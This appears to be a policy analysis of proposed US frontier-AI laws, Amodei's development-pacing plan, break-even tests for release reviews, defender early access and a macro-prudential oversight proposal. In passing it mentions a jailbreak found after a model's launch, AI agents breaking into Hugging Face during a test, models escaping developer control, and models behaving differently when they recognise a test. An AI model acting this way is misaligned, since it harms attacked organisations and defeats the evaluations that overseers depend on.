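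Anthropic's Fable 5 shows how the differences between the bills might matter. Amazon's researchers found the jailbreak after the launch, so officials could have approved the model under the MONITOR Act and still missed the problem. Under the July FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department could suspend a model only to address an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). A jailbreak whose results much weaker models could match would probably not have qualified, and Fable might have stayed online. But the department could presumably still have used export controls, unless Congress also restricted when it could use them.

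Hashim and colleagues point out that the MONITOR Act would in effect put the administration's current practice into law. The Center for American Progress also describes July's "green light" for GPT-5.6 as formalising government approval of public releases. If developers already need permission in practice, a statute with clear standards could improve their position, but if the current pressure is as voluntary as the White House insists, the Act would be a large new restriction.

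All three bills depend on a regulator that barely exists. The July FRONTIER Act relied on a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, whose office it created in a single line of the definitions, according to the LessWrong post *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*. The SAFE AI Act would need far more staff. A good AI engineer can earn $1 million a year, so placing ten evaluators at each of six companies would cost $60 million a year, while the federal testing centre's appropriation is $15 million. Congress has at least considered a budget of the right size. The June draft would have raised the appropriation to $100 million and let the centre pay experts more than the normal civil-service scale.

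Private testing organisations would be easier to staff, but they could become too friendly with the companies they check. Under Trahan's July bill, government auditors would report every year on whether these organisations were still independent. The reports would help Congress notice a problem, though possibly a year after it began.

### Would any of them protect the payment system?

None of the three bills seems to include a duty specific to banks or payments. They would reduce risks to the financial system only indirectly, by making developers less likely to release a model without safeguards or warning if it is very good at hacking. The bills also give Treasury and the bank regulators no obvious role. Trahan's list of agencies that would have worked with the testing centre under the June draft named the Justice, Energy, Defense and Homeland Security departments, but included Treasury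 only among "other federal agencies".

The definitions may not fit a financial crisis either. Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property in a single incident. Consider three attacks on banks:

- **Stopped payments.** An attack keeps a large bank from sending payments for three days. Other banks run short of cash, but everyone gets their money in the end. The disruption could be severe, yet it is doubtful that anyone lost property.
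- **Many small thefts.** Criminals use one model to steal $6 million from each of 200 community banks. The total is $1.2 billion, but a court might treat each theft as a separate incident. FPF notes that the June draft had no single-incident test, so the losses could have been added together.
- **A directed attack.** A criminal uses a model to corrupt the records of several banks and destroys $2 billion. SB 53 covers cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. If the criminal was closely directing the model, this might not count.

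All three are closer to bank supervisors' concerns than a model that escapes and attacks by itself. A federal law could cover them by listing a long interruption of payments as a catastrophe and by counting linked attacks together.

The SAFE AI Act's liability rule is similarly unclear. If an AI agent broke into a bank during a test, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face, the bank could probably sue the developer. If a thief told the agent to break in, the thief would have intended the attack but the developer would not, so the final text would have to make clear whose intention counts.

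The most useful provision for banks may have been in the June draft's cybersecurity title, which would have extended an information-sharing law that expires on 11 December. GOLD EAGLE, the government's vulnerability clearinghouse, depends on that law. Congress could renew it without settling any of the arguments about frontier models.

New York has the closest link to finance because its AI office is part of the Department of Financial Services, which supervises state-chartered banks and insurers and enforces its own cybersecurity rules for them. Officials who heard about a dangerous incident at an AI developer would already have contacts at the banks and could warn them the same day, though the RAISE Act does not seem to require this.

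### Amodei's plan

On 30 November, three days before Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act, Anthropic's chief executive outlined his own proposal for a federal law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) lists five elements: mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and audits, evaluators who work inside the companies, a speed limit on AI systems that improve AI, and a wider government role in setting the pace of development. Under his proposal, the government could block training it considered too risky. Amodei rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

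The speed limit would make a developer wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to help build the next one. During the wait, evaluators could study the new model, and the developer could keep working with its older ones. The aim is to prevent a loop in which each AI system, before anyone has checked it, quickly builds a better one.

The wait would affect a bank differently from a 60-day delay in release, because the developer could give the new model to trusted partners on the first day, and they could look for flaws while its own researchers waited to use it. Customers would be affected later, when the next model arrived late. If companies finished a much stronger model every 90 days, a 90-day wait would mean that none of them ever used its newest model for research. The rule would apply at most a quarter of the time if models that much stronger came only once a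 year.

The wait is also riskier than a release review in the race with China, because it would slow development itself.

Others think the plan is too weak. Lifland argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development. The U.S. lead over China is much shorter than that, so Lifland wants a pause as soon as possible, followed by an international deal. This criticism is about losing control of superintelligent AI, not about cyberattacks on banks. A much shorter delay could still help banks if maintainers used it to fix software.

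### Is it regulatory capture?

David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term means that companies shape the rules for their own benefit, usually by making it harder for others to compete. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the September essay that preceded the plan, Amodei wrote that Anthropic's support for regulation had already brought accusations of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture.

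Anthropic's motives are hard to judge from outside, so it is more useful to ask which rules would actually favour large developers.

| Rule | Would large developers gain on smaller ones? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plans and incident reports (SB 53, RAISE Act) | Probably not | They bear most of the duties, and small companies are mostly exempt |
| Audits that increase with size (July FRONTIER Act) | No | They pay the most |
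| Approval before release (MONITOR Act) | Yes | They can sell older models while they wait |
| Evaluators inside the company (SAFE AI Act, Amodei) | Yes, unless small developers are exempt | The cost is similar for a company of any size |
| Liability for a model's actions (SAFE AI Act) | Probably not | They can afford to pay, so victims will sue them |
| A 60-to-90-day wait (Amodei) | It depends on the wording | Either everyone waits or only the leader does |
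| Overriding state laws (June draft) | Yes | Most of the state duties apply to them |

Requiring approval before release is the clearest example of a rule that would burden new companies more than established ones. If a new company spends $50 million a month on staff and computing, a two-month approval process would mean spending $100 million before it could sell anything. Anthropic would meanwhile keep earning money from its models already on sale.

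The July FRONTIER Act shows how to avoid this. Its heaviest duties applied to developers with $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending, roughly five companies according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, another LessWrong post. Rules that apply only to companies this large can hardly keep a startup out. They might discourage a company just below the thresholds from growing, as the French labour rules did at 50 employees, but few companies would give up billions in sales to avoid being audited.

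The effect of Amodei's wait depends on what "much stronger" means. If it means stronger than anything else on the market, only the leading developer has to wait, and its rivals can catch up. Anthropic has one of the strongest models, so it would often have to wait itself. If it means stronger than the developer's own previous model, every developer has to wait, and the leading companies are more likely to keep their lead. Sacks's charge is much more plausible under the second meaning.

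In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been privately showing to members of Congress. The draft would have let the government block a model only if there was a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damages, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The draft would also have overridden some state laws and let developers pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

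Anthropic had an obvious interest in this test, because four months earlier the government had shut down its best models over a jailbreak that would almost certainly have failed it. The test has some merit, since it would stop officials from banning a model on thin evidence. But Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the test could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic said it would revise the draft after the criticism.

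Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that competition pushes AI companies to take risks and that Amodei's concern may be genuine. Karpf objects that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow, and that the industry should not police itself. These objections are a good reason for Congress, rather than the companies, to write the definitions and thresholds, but they do not show that the proposals are wrong. Anthropic postponed training its next model at its own expense, and the SAFE AI Act's sponsors, who do not sell AI, also want evaluators inside the companies and limits on how fast models improve.

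### After the November election

Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins in November and will take control in January. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. According to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), strong AI legislation has become much more likely. AI seems to have decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures, but industry-funded campaign groups did poorly, while those that favoured safety rules did well.

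None of the three bills is likely to pass before then. Bills that have not become law expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce theirs. Democratic leaders will then decide which bills reach the House floor, which should make a vote there much easier to get.

Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a veto by President Trump would take two-thirds of both houses. Trump has signed two orders that favour light regulation of AI, one of which called for a federal law to preempt state AI laws. Republican senators may therefore ask for preemption in return for their votes, and the bargain that Trahan and Obernolte offered in June could return. Democrats would have more bargaining power this time, because the state laws stay in force if the talks fail.

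How soon a law takes effect may matter as much as whether it has the votes to pass. If Trump signed the SAFE AI Act on 1 July 2027, most of its duties would begin on 1 January 2029. If open models continue to lag closed ones by as much as they do now, criminals will by then have been able to download a model as good at hacking as GPT-6.2 Astra for at least a year and a half.

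## How can the two kinds of cost be weighed?

Congress will have to decide how much delay to accept for a lower risk of attack, whichever bill it takes up. Nobody knows how likely a new model is to cause a major attack on banks, so an ordinary cost-benefit calculation would rest on a guess. Analysts can instead use break-even analysis to work out how much good a rule would have to do to justify its cost.

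Federal agencies already use this method for threats they cannot predict. *Reducing the Threat of Improvised Explosive Device Attacks* (National Academies, 2018) describes how the Department of Homeland Security assessed a proposed security programme for ammonium nitrate, which bombers can use as an explosive. The department used the cost of the Oklahoma City bombing to calculate how often similar attacks would have to happen for the programme to pay for itself.

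### The break-even test

A government review of a new model is worthwhile if

**reduction in probability × loss > cost of delay + cost of running the review**

- **Reduction in probability** is the chance of a major attack without the review, minus the chance with it. An attack that criminals could carry out just as well with a foreign model doesn't count, because the review would not prevent it. If the review also keeps the model from defenders, the reduction gets smaller.
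- **Loss** is everything the attack would cost the bank, other banks, their customers and taxpayers.
- **Cost of delay** is the value of a day's access multiplied by the days lost, as before. The value includes what customers gain, not only the developer's sales.
- **Cost of running the review** covers testers' pay, computing and the time of the developer's staff.

This example uses invented numbers. A major attack would cost $100 billion, each day's access to the new model is worth $50 million, and the review delays access by 30 days and costs $10 million to run. The delay costs $1.5 billion, so the total is $1.51 billion, or 1.51 percent of the loss from an attack. To justify its cost, the review has to lower the probability of the attack by about 1.5 percentage points.

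The next table varies the loss and the value of a day's access by a factor of ten in either direction. Each cell gives the reduction in probability, in percentage points, that would justify the review.

| Loss from an attack | A day's access is worth $5 million | $50 million | $500 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 1.6 | 15.1 | Impossible: the review costs more than the attack |
| $100 billion | 0.16 | 1.51 | 15 |
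| $1 trillion | 0.016 | 0.15 | 1.5 |

In the bottom left corner, reviews would be worthwhile if just one in every 6,250 prevented an attack, while in the top right corner no review could be worthwhile. Two people can therefore accept the same test and still disagree about whether a 30-day review is worthwhile.

The cost of running the review hardly affects the answer, which suggests that the government should spend more on testers if that shortens the review. Paying $100 million to finish in 15 days would reduce the total from $1.51 billion to $850 million. If the review overlaps with the developer's own tests and adds only nine days, the total falls to $460 million and the required reduction to 0.46 points.

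A review also cannot remove more risk than the model creates. Suppose the review has a 39 percent chance of finding a dangerous weakness, as in the earlier example of a 30-day test, and that finding the weakness always prevents the attack. A 30-day delay would then be worthwhile only if the model had at least a 3.9 percent chance of causing the attack. For a nine-day delay, the minimum would be 1.2 percent.

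### What the test leaves out

The test gives the minimum risk reduction a rule needs to pass, but officials must still estimate the actual reduction. Sunstein (2014), in *The Limits of Quantification*, suggests estimating upper and lower bounds. If officials are confident that a review lowers the risk by between 2 and 5 points, it passes in the main example. If they can say only that the reduction is between 0.1 and 5 points, the test is inconclusive, and Sunstein would have them state under what conditions the rule makes sense and which facts are missing.

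Officials can also greatly overestimate or underestimate the probability. *Dark Speculation* (2025) examines what happens when a regulator or insurer greatly overestimates the risk of a catastrophe. In the main example, a regulator who believes a review lowers the probability by 3 points, when it really lowers it by 0.3, would approve the review even though it costs five times as much as it saves. According to The Regulatory Review's *Managing Uncertainty in Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2026), law professors Jonathan Masur and Eric Posner think leaving costs and benefits unquantified may be causing both too much regulation and too little.

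Rare, extreme losses make the average loss hard to estimate. Suppose that out of every 100 attacks, 99 cost $1 billion each and one costs $2 trillion. The average is about $21 billion, but there is a 74 percent chance that a record of 30 attacks would include no $2 trillion attack, and an estimate based on that record would be $1 billion. Under the test, a 1 percent chance of losing $100 billion also counts as no worse than a certain loss of $1 billion. Most people would pay extra to avoid the gamble, so a country might reasonably accept a review that narrowly fails the test.

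The test also leaves out who bears the losses. Depositors who never use AI could bear part of the loss from a bad release, and a community bank's customers could bear part of the loss from delaying a better security tool.

Regulators sometimes act on such concerns even when a rule's measurable benefits seem likely to fall short of its costs. In 2014 the Department of Transportation required rear-view cameras in new cars, although it expected the rule to cost at least $546 million and bring measurable benefits of at most $595 million, and more likely $265 million to $396 million. It noted that many of the victims were very young children, some of them run over by their own parents. Sunstein estimates that costs exceeded measurable benefits by $200 million or more on most reasonable assumptions, so the rule made sense only if the unmeasured benefits were worth at least that much.

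### When is waiting worth something?

The simple test also treats a release as a single decision, but officials can wait, learn more and then decide. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Real Options Analysis Could Help Improve Regulatory Decisions* makes this point about regulation in general. The chance to decide later has value only if new information could change the decision.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous. Releasing it gains society $10 billion if it is safe and loses $50 billion if it is dangerous. Waiting 30 days to test it costs $1.5 billion, and the developer withholds the model if the test shows it is dangerous.

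| Choice | Average result |
|---|---|
| Release now | $4 billion gain |
| Wait 30 days and learn nothing | $2.5 billion gain |
| Wait for a test that catches 39 percent of dangerous models | $4.45 billion gain |
| Wait for a perfect test | $7.5 billion gain |

Waiting is worthwhile here if the test catches more than 30 percent of dangerous models. But even a perfect test is useless if the developer releases the model regardless of the result, as the June order allows. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which studies when companies should adopt AI, similarly argues that waiting preserves a real option only if there is a meaningful decision left to make.

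Waiting is worth most when a release is irreversible, as it is for the open-weight models that the August framework leaves out.

However, some information comes only from use, as with the weakness in Anthropic's Fable 5. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, distinguish learning by waiting from learning by doing. They recommend that regulators cap how fast a company can scale up a technology and adjust the cap as evidence arrives. They prove that this policy gives the best guaranteed result when the regulator doesn't know how the company learns or how much of the harm to others the company ignores.

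A staged release works much like this cap if each expansion depends on what the previous group found. But the proof assumes a single company that the regulator can control, so it doesn't cover a foreign rival. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models the risk of catastrophes caused by AI development itself when one country leads and another follows. Two ways of slowing the leader reduce the risk from its own models from 75 percent to 65 or 68 percent. When the follower keeps racing, the same measures raise the global risk from 80 percent to 97 or 87 percent. These figures depend heavily on the model's assumptions, and a short release review would slow development much less. Still, a review could raise the probability of a catastrophe, and it would then fail the break-even test no matter how little it costs.

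Officials also have to decide what to do if the time runs out before the testers have an answer. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, contrasts two kinds of promise: a ceiling, which fixes the acceptable risk but not the delay, and a deadline, which fixes the delay but not the risk. The 30-day limit in the June order is a deadline. Developers can plan around it, but it gives the public no assurance about how safe a model is on day 31. A ceiling would give that assurance, but could hold a model back for years if safety research went badly.

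### Does early access for defenders lower both costs?

Giving defenders a model first can lower the probability of an attack, because they can fix flaws before attackers get it. It can also lower the cost of a delay, because defenders can use the model while everyone else waits. If trusted partners account for a fifth of the value of a day's access, the delay in the main example costs $1.2 billion instead of $1.5 billion. The reduction in attack probability needed to break even then falls to 1.2 percentage points, even if defenders fix no flaws.

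*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to explain why the order of access matters. In its model, giving attackers and defenders a better AI system speeds up both, but attacks become more frequent because attackers have fewer steps to complete and still finish first. In the same model, attacks are about a fifth less frequent if defenders get Mythos Preview first than if it is released publicly.

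In the researchers' main case, the best head start is 168 days. This is only illustrative, because they chose the cost of delay themselves and had a panel of AI personas estimate the models' abilities. They also assume that attackers stay a generation behind until the developer releases its model, but Z.ai was due to publish a model with similar hacking skills after 143 days.

*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) provides some evidence from real software. It compares 13 named members of Project Glasswing with Chinese technology firms, which Anthropic's terms exclude. After the project launched, the members' disclosures of flaws more than doubled relative to the Chinese firms', and the members fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of the members' flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two thirds.

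That last result is less impressive than it sounds, because the number of exploited flaws did not change. If a company's disclosed flaws rise from 1,000 to 2,000 and 14 are exploited in each case, the exploited share halves. The better reading is that defenders found many more flaws and that disclosing them did not help attackers, despite serious worries beforehand that it would. Mosk also cannot tell whether users installed the patches.

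Companies without access may have benefited indirectly. After the launch, independent researchers who had searched only Glasswing members' code reported 57 percent fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many in other companies' code.

The results for open-source software look much worse, and the backlog has grown since May. According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Anthropic had listed 37,966 findings by 9 November and marked only 217 as fixed. Since September, it had added nearly 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes. The true number of fixes is probably higher because some go unannounced, but not all the findings are useful. For example, the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports.

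Large companies can assign their own engineers to fix a flaw, while a volunteer maintainer may have nobody to ask. Early access therefore seems to work when the people who get the model can fix the software themselves. It fails when they can only report flaws to someone else, when a rival model comes out before the flaws are patched, or when the organisations most at risk don't get access.

Anthropic has addressed the last problem by widening access. In June it added about 150 organisations to the original 50 or so (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026), and in October it gave additional vetted security teams access to models with reduced safeguards (The Hacker News, *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams*, 2026). But each new partner makes a leak slightly more likely, and more findings won't help maintainers who are already behind.

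### Comparing the instruments

A review could pass the break-even test and still be a worse choice than another measure. Under federal guidance, as summarized by the National Academies, agencies should consider alternatives, including insurance and liability, before they regulate.

| Instrument | What it can prevent | How fast it acts | What it delays | How easily officials can reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
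| Bank security duties | Break-ins with any model, and their spread inside a bank | Months for simple measures, years for old core systems | Banks' other technology projects | Fairly easily, but banks don't get their money back |
| Staged release | Attacks with the new model before defenders have fixed the worst flaws | At once | Public access | Very easily: the developer widens access |
| Mandatory review | Release of a model with weak safeguards or unexpected abilities | Days or weeks, once a law exists | Access for everyone the law does not exempt | One delay ends by itself, but repeal takes an act of Congress |
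| Liability | Careless releases, if developers expect to lose in court | Years for a judgment, though the threat works sooner | Nothing directly, but a nervous developer may wait | Slowly, through courts or legislation |
| Insurance | Little directly, but lower premiums can reward good security | When policies come up for renewal | Nothing directly | Easily: policies expire |

Systemic risk undermines insurance more than any other instrument. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 banks, each with a 1 percent chance of a $5 million loss in a year. It expects about ten claims, or $50 million. If a flaw in shared software causes that loss at 300 of the banks in one week, the insurer owes $1.5 billion. An insurer that foresees this will probably cap its payments or exclude such events, leaving banks without cover in a crisis.

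Liability also fails when a loss is too large for the developer to pay, so both instruments work better for frequent, moderate losses than for a single enormous one.

For the enormous loss, bank security duties and staged release work well together, because a staged release gives banks some protection while they do the slower work of improving their security. A mandatory review adds most when a developer would otherwise skip the staged release or ignore a bad test result. If developers already stage their releases and act on bad results reliably, the review barely reduces the probability of an attack and is unlikely to pass the break-even test.

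### An early-warning system modelled on bank regulation

All these instruments deal with one model, developer or bank at a time. In *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, Mehta (2026) argues that AI regulators need a way to notice risks building up across a whole industry, like the one bank regulators created after 2008. The two-layer proposal borrows from Basel III, the international rules that require banks to hold more capital against riskier assets. It covers only the systems that AI developers use internally, so it would not determine whether a model is released to the public.

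The first layer is for warnings. Company staff, outside researchers and government testers would report dangerous capabilities, thefts and signs that a model was escaping control. A government clearinghouse would rank the reports and send them to specialist teams with prepared plans, such as isolating a network or revoking access. The clearinghouse would also raise alerts about patterns across companies, such as the same type of jailbreak working on models from two developers within one reporting period.

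In the second layer, three indicators determine how tightly a company must control a model. Mehta illustrates them with a hypothetical research agent, Model X, and stresses that the thresholds are only examples.

| Indicator | What it combines | Model X | Trigger | Could anyone measure it now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective Compute-at-Risk | Training compute × autonomy × reach | 6.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> or more | Compute, yes. Autonomy and reach are judgements on a scale from 0 to 1. |
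| Cumulative Red-Team Hours | Hours of expert testing, weighted by the testers' independence and access | 588 | Below 1,000 | Hours, yes. The weights are placeholders. |
| Alignment Robustness Score | How consistently the model behaves safely under pressure, from 0 to 1 | 0.62 | Below 0.75 | Only as well as the tests allow, and some models behave differently when they recognise a test. |

Model X fails on all three. Its developer would have to isolate it from most of the network, stop it from writing to software that other systems use, add no new users or tools, and pay for independent tests.

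The scoring cleverly penalizes secrecy and discounts testing by the developer's own staff. The best estimate of Model X's compute at risk is only 3.15 × 10<sup>25</sup>, below the trigger, but the regulator uses the top of the possible range because the developer disclosed too little about the agent's tools. Testers logged 1,680 hours, but most of the testers worked for the developer, so their hours count for much less.

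A more serious problem is that the proposal measures autonomy and reach relative to the most advanced system in the industry. If rivals' agents became twice as autonomous, Model X's score would halve and fall below the trigger, although the model had not changed. If every company's agents became twice as autonomous, the scores would not change, even though the system should detect that kind of industry-wide build-up. Mehta would also track benchmark results and dangerous-capability tests, which should catch some of this build-up, but a fixed scale would be safer.

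Bank capital absorbs a loss after it happens, while Mehta's buffers are restrictions and extra tests that can only make a loss less likely. Mehta acknowledges that AI has no equivalent of a central bank that can lend in a crisis, that the industry-wide measurements do not yet exist, and that the ratios could give false assurance.

Companies may hesitate to join even a voluntary pilot. Mehta suggests sending the reports to the export-control bureau of the Commerce Department, which forced Anthropic to suspend two models in June. Mehta does list government abuse as a danger and proposes legal limits on how officials can use the data.

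The warning layer looks ready for a trial much sooner than the indicators, because a company can report a break-in without first agreeing on how to score autonomy. Mehta proposes staging incidents, such as an attempted theft through a developer's internal agent, to measure how quickly a report reaches people who can act on it. For banks, these exercises should include a flaw in payment software, since none of the proposal's four specialist teams covers finance.
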